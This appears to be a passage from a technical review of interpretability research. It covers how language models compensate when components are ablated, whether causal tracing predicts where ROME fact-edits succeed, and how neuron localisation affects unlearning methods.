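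Compensation is less regular for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but disrupting it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) disrupted individual heads in several models on up to a million tokens of text. They found such compensation for many of the later heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the prediction even improved.

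They attribute possibly 30% of the compensation to the final normalisation step. Let $S$ be the number by which this step divides the residual stream in the clean run, and $S'$ the number after the disruption. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP blocks run in parallel, the change in the correct token's logit $z$ is

$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d$$

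where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a useful head usually shortens the residual stream, so $S'$ is smaller than $S$ and the step magnifies everything that remains. If $z = 15$, $\Delta d = -0.5$ and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, so that $S/S' = 1.02$, the first term is $+0.30$ and the second is $-0.51$. The logit falls by only 0.21, although no other component has changed its output.

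How often the divisor shrinks also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head had its largest direct effects, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement came from other text, 99% when it was the mean and 100% when it was zero.

### Compensation in small and large models

Models differ in how much they compensate for a removed component, so the same direct contribution can produce very different measured effects. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zeroed heads that retrieve the right name in indirect object identification. They compared Pythia models at the point where the removed heads had directly contributed 0.5 logits. In Pythia-410M, the rest of the model compensated fully, and the logit difference ended about 0.05 above its clean value. In Pythia-12B, it ended about 0.38 below. An experimenter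 who looked only at the output would conclude that the heads were useless in the small model and important in the large one.

The difference comes partly from heads that normally suppress the name the model is about to give. These heads lower the logit difference by about 1.1 in Pythia-410M and 0.2 in Pythia-12B. Removing the retrieving heads also weakens this suppression, and the smaller model has more of it to lose. When Gupta and colleagues zeroed ten heads in GPT-2 XL, the model compensated by 0.97 logits. Weaker suppression contributed 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalisation contributed the remaining 0.14 or so.

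Interventions other than zeroing also produce compensation. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision, using deliberately poor settings. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that scoring components one at a time in the intact model can give an irrelevant component exactly the same score as a backup that has no effect until another component fails. It instead measures every head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. In GPT-2 small, a known backup outranked another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model (50% is chance). Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered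 the 94% to 40%, so the method does not just pick out heads that respond to any damage. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

It is unclear whether such components really wait for a failure. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that they oppose the main components all the time, and that disruption merely releases this opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons gradually from their normal activations ($\lambda = 1$) to their activations on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$), and measured how much each later unit contributed to the verdict:

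$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A unit that switches on only after a failure should give a flat line followed by a bend, while a unit with a negative $\gamma$ that responds in proportion should give a straight line falling towards $\lambda = 1$. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two values between them fairly well, with $R^2$ from 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

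The straight line does not rule out backups that are dormant in the intact model. With $b = 1$ and $\gamma = -1$, a unit contributes 0 at $\lambda = 1$, 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and 2 at $\lambda = -1$. It looks dormant at $\lambda = 1$ because its own support for the answer and its opposition to the main neuron happen to cancel there. Ahmad and colleagues also selected units whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. They tested only two intermediate values, so they could have missed a slight curve. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law.

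Other evidence suggests that layers oppose each other in undisturbed models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, the two contributions pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about $-0.2$. Interventions showed that a layer corrects the previous layer more when that layer contributes more. GPT-2 does not have this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain the backup heads found in GPT-2.

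Testing with Gaussian noise at several levels could help show whether later layers always cancel part of a component's effect or a backup takes over only after severe damage, provided the rest of the computation is roughly linear. Suppose the component directly adds 1 logit per unit of activation. If later layers always cancel 0.7 of that, the measured effect is 0.3 logits per unit at every noise level. If a backup takes over only after severe damage, the effect is about 1 logit per unit under small noise and much less per unit when the activation is completely replaced.

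The accounts also differ on whether the measured effect of 0.3 is too small. If the opposition is always present, 0.3 is the component's net contribution in the intact model, and the direct effect of 1 overstates its role. If the backup reacts only to damage, the component contributes the full 1 in normal use, so 0.3 is too small.

### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to decide where to edit facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer to a prompt. For GPT-J, they chose layer 6 as the default based on average tracing results. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects for that fact.

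In 2023, Hase, Bansal and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact by restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, then edited it with ROME at each of nine layers. One edit made the model place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. To measure success, they computed

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

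where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A rise from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.90.

The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was $-0.13$ at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Across all edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers researchers usually edit, yet editing those layers still worked.

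These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the lower scores at the last layer. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The largest gain came from a task that copies the conditions of causal tracing, where the edit has to make the model give the right answer while the subject stays noisy.

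Hase and colleagues infer that finding where activations carry information about a fact during a run, as tracing does, is a different problem from finding where a change of weights will alter the answer, as editing requires. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may be able to outweigh what five or ten others contribute. They call this a hypothesis, and find it surprising because later layers usually depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

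Causal tracing can still be useful for editing despite this result. Hase and colleagues point out that tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and that ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. Their experiments concern which layer to edit for an individual fact. Averaging tracing results over many facts can still identify a good default layer, even if differences in those results between facts don't show which layer to edit for each one.

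Another reply is that editing methods based on tracing succeed. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* cites *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) as showing that tracing-guided editing can rival fine-tuning and in-context editing. The cited paper compares ROME with fine-tuning a single layer and with putting the new information in the prompt. This comparison tests whole methods, so it cannot show that ROME works because it edits a traced layer. Hase and colleagues had already found that ROME works at almost any layer. Answering their objection would require comparing the same method at traced and untraced layers for each fact.

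### Locating knowledge in order to remove it

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge and keeps the rest. Many methods first locate the neurons or weights that seem responsible for that knowledge, then change only those. Researchers normally don't know where the knowledge is stored, so two groups planted it themselves.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the invented personal details of 1,200 people. They divided the people into six groups and chose a different random 5% of the eligible weights for each group. Text about a group could change only that group's weights. Unlearning methods then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

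Existing methods stopped the models from stating the details, but they selected weights very imprecisely, and attacks could bring the details back. When Boglioni and colleagues applied a simple gradient-based method to the correct weights, it erased the details well, and the erasure withstood the attacks. Correct localisation can therefore help, at least with removing knowledge, and some of the disappointing results elsewhere may come from methods that locate knowledge badly.

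The design includes a random control, since the three groups to forget occupy 15% of the eligible weights and about 15% of a random selection would therefore be correct. The design also puts methods that select whole neurons at a disadvantage. A neuron with 2,000 incoming weights has about 100 assigned to each group, so every neuron has weights from every group, and no ranking of neurons could do much better than chance. Ordinary training may concentrate knowledge in particular neurons more than this design does.

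In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted synthetic facts through known sets of parameters, and a localisation score identified the right set almost perfectly (0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But changing the set that stored the fact worked better than changing the other set for only 17 of 36 facts, about what chance would give. Making the change through LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model, was better for 35 of the 36.

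One fixed choice did better than choosing a location for each fact, as in the study by Hase and colleagues. Part of LoRA's advantage may come from the kind of change it allows rather than where it acts. The results of the two planting experiments are compatible, because changing the weights that store a fact can work well even if another intervention works better.

Qian and colleagues therefore rank neurons by what the planned update would do. For each neuron $g$, they use gradients to predict how much changing its output weights would help the model forget ($e_F$), how much it would damage knowledge to keep ($e_R$) or other protected behaviour ($e_P$), and how much it would affect neutral text ($e_N$). The score is

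$$s(g) = \frac{e_F - \max(e_R, e_P, 0)}{|e_N| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has a forgetting effect of 5 and a damage of 4, another has 3 and 0.5, and both have a neutral effect of 1. Ranking by forgetting alone puts the first neuron on top, but the scores are about 1 and 2.5. In tests against ten other ways of selecting neurons, with two training objectives, their full method had the higher average in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero.

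The best neurons to change also depend on the training objective. When Qian and colleagues selected equally large sets for two similar objectives, the sets' intersection over union was 0.143, so two sets of 100 neurons would share about 25. A list of neurons to change is therefore incomplete unless it states the method that will be used to change them.

### Forget, retain and conflict neurons

A neuron can rank high because it supports the knowledge to remove, a skill to keep, or both. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *CLUE* that existing localisation methods combine these cases in one importance score and then treat all the selected neurons alike. That can destroy useful skills or leave some of the unwanted knowledge in place.

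One method finds a circuit for the knowledge to forget and another for the skills to retain, and represents each as a network of AND and OR gates. A solver then looks for components that can be changed to break the first circuit while leaving the second intact. Suppose the unwanted answer requires A AND B, and a useful skill requires B AND C. Changing A alone is enough, so A is a forget neuron, and B and C are retain neurons. If the unwanted answer instead requires A OR B, both have to change, but the skill still needs B, so no solution exists and B is a conflict neuron.

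Chen and colleagues first train the forget neurons to lose the knowledge, then train the conflict neurons with a combined objective that also rewards keeping the skill. They apply this to dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity and biology, and to harmful answers, in two 7-billion-parameter models. They report that it improves both forgetting and retention compared with other localisation methods, while changing fewer parameters.

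Several simplifications limit what we can conclude from this about neurons. The paper calls the nodes of its circuits neurons, but they are components such as MLP layers and the query, key and value matrices of heads. Many components add to a result gradually, but the method treats them as OR gates in the circuit to forget and as AND gates in the circuit to retain. This treatment is cautious, but it makes conflicts more likely.

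The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from classifying the components and how much from the two-stage training procedure. None of the baselines (four other localisation methods and three fine-tuning methods) selects components at random. Training the same number of randomly chosen components with the same procedure would separate the two effects.

### Neurons with several functions and functions spread over neurons

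Sorting neurons into categories does not help if the functions do not line up with neurons at all. Suppose a model has to carry two quantities, $x$ and $y$, and stores them in two neurons as

$$a_1 = x + y, \qquad a_2 = x - y$$

Suppose two neurons have activations $a_1 = x + y$ and $a_2 = x - y$. Later layers recover $x$ as $(a_1 + a_2)/2$ for one task and $y$ as $(a_1 - a_2)/2$ for another. With $x = y = 1$, the activations are 2 and 0, and setting the first neuron to zero changes both recovered values to 0. Gaussian noise on either neuron disturbs both tasks equally, so ranking the neurons by effect gives the same result for each task, which wrongly suggests that the tasks share a mechanism.

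Changing the neurons together separates the tasks. Lowering both activations by 1 gives 1 and $-1$, which sets $x$ to 0 and leaves $y$ at 1. The useful unit here is a direction, a fixed pattern of changes across neurons. This is one reason researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for directions, and why Ahmad and colleagues included directions from the weight matrices alongside single neurons.

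A function can also be spread across so many neurons that none has a large effect. If 400 neurons each add 0.01 to a logit difference, they add 4 in total, enough to make the right answer about 55 times as likely as the wrong one. An experiment with a standard error of 0.01 per neuron would detect few of them. A single neuron that adds 0.2 would rank first, although it contributes only a twentieth as much as the group.

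In real models, some functions seem to be concentrated in a few components, while others share components. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Ahmad and colleagues traced 53% of the true-or-false verdict to one neuron in layer 18. For memorised text, Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier work in which attribution methods picked largely the same neurons for different passages. These neurons may help the model recite in general, and changing them to remove one passage could damage its recall of the others.

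Measuring the same neurons on several tasks can help show whether a large effect is specific to one task. A neuron with an effect of 2 on every task, including the target task, ranks above a neuron with an effect of 1 on the target task and 0 on the others. But the second neuron is the better candidate for a function specific to the target task. Finding functions that no single neuron performs alone requires testing groups of neurons or directions in activation space.
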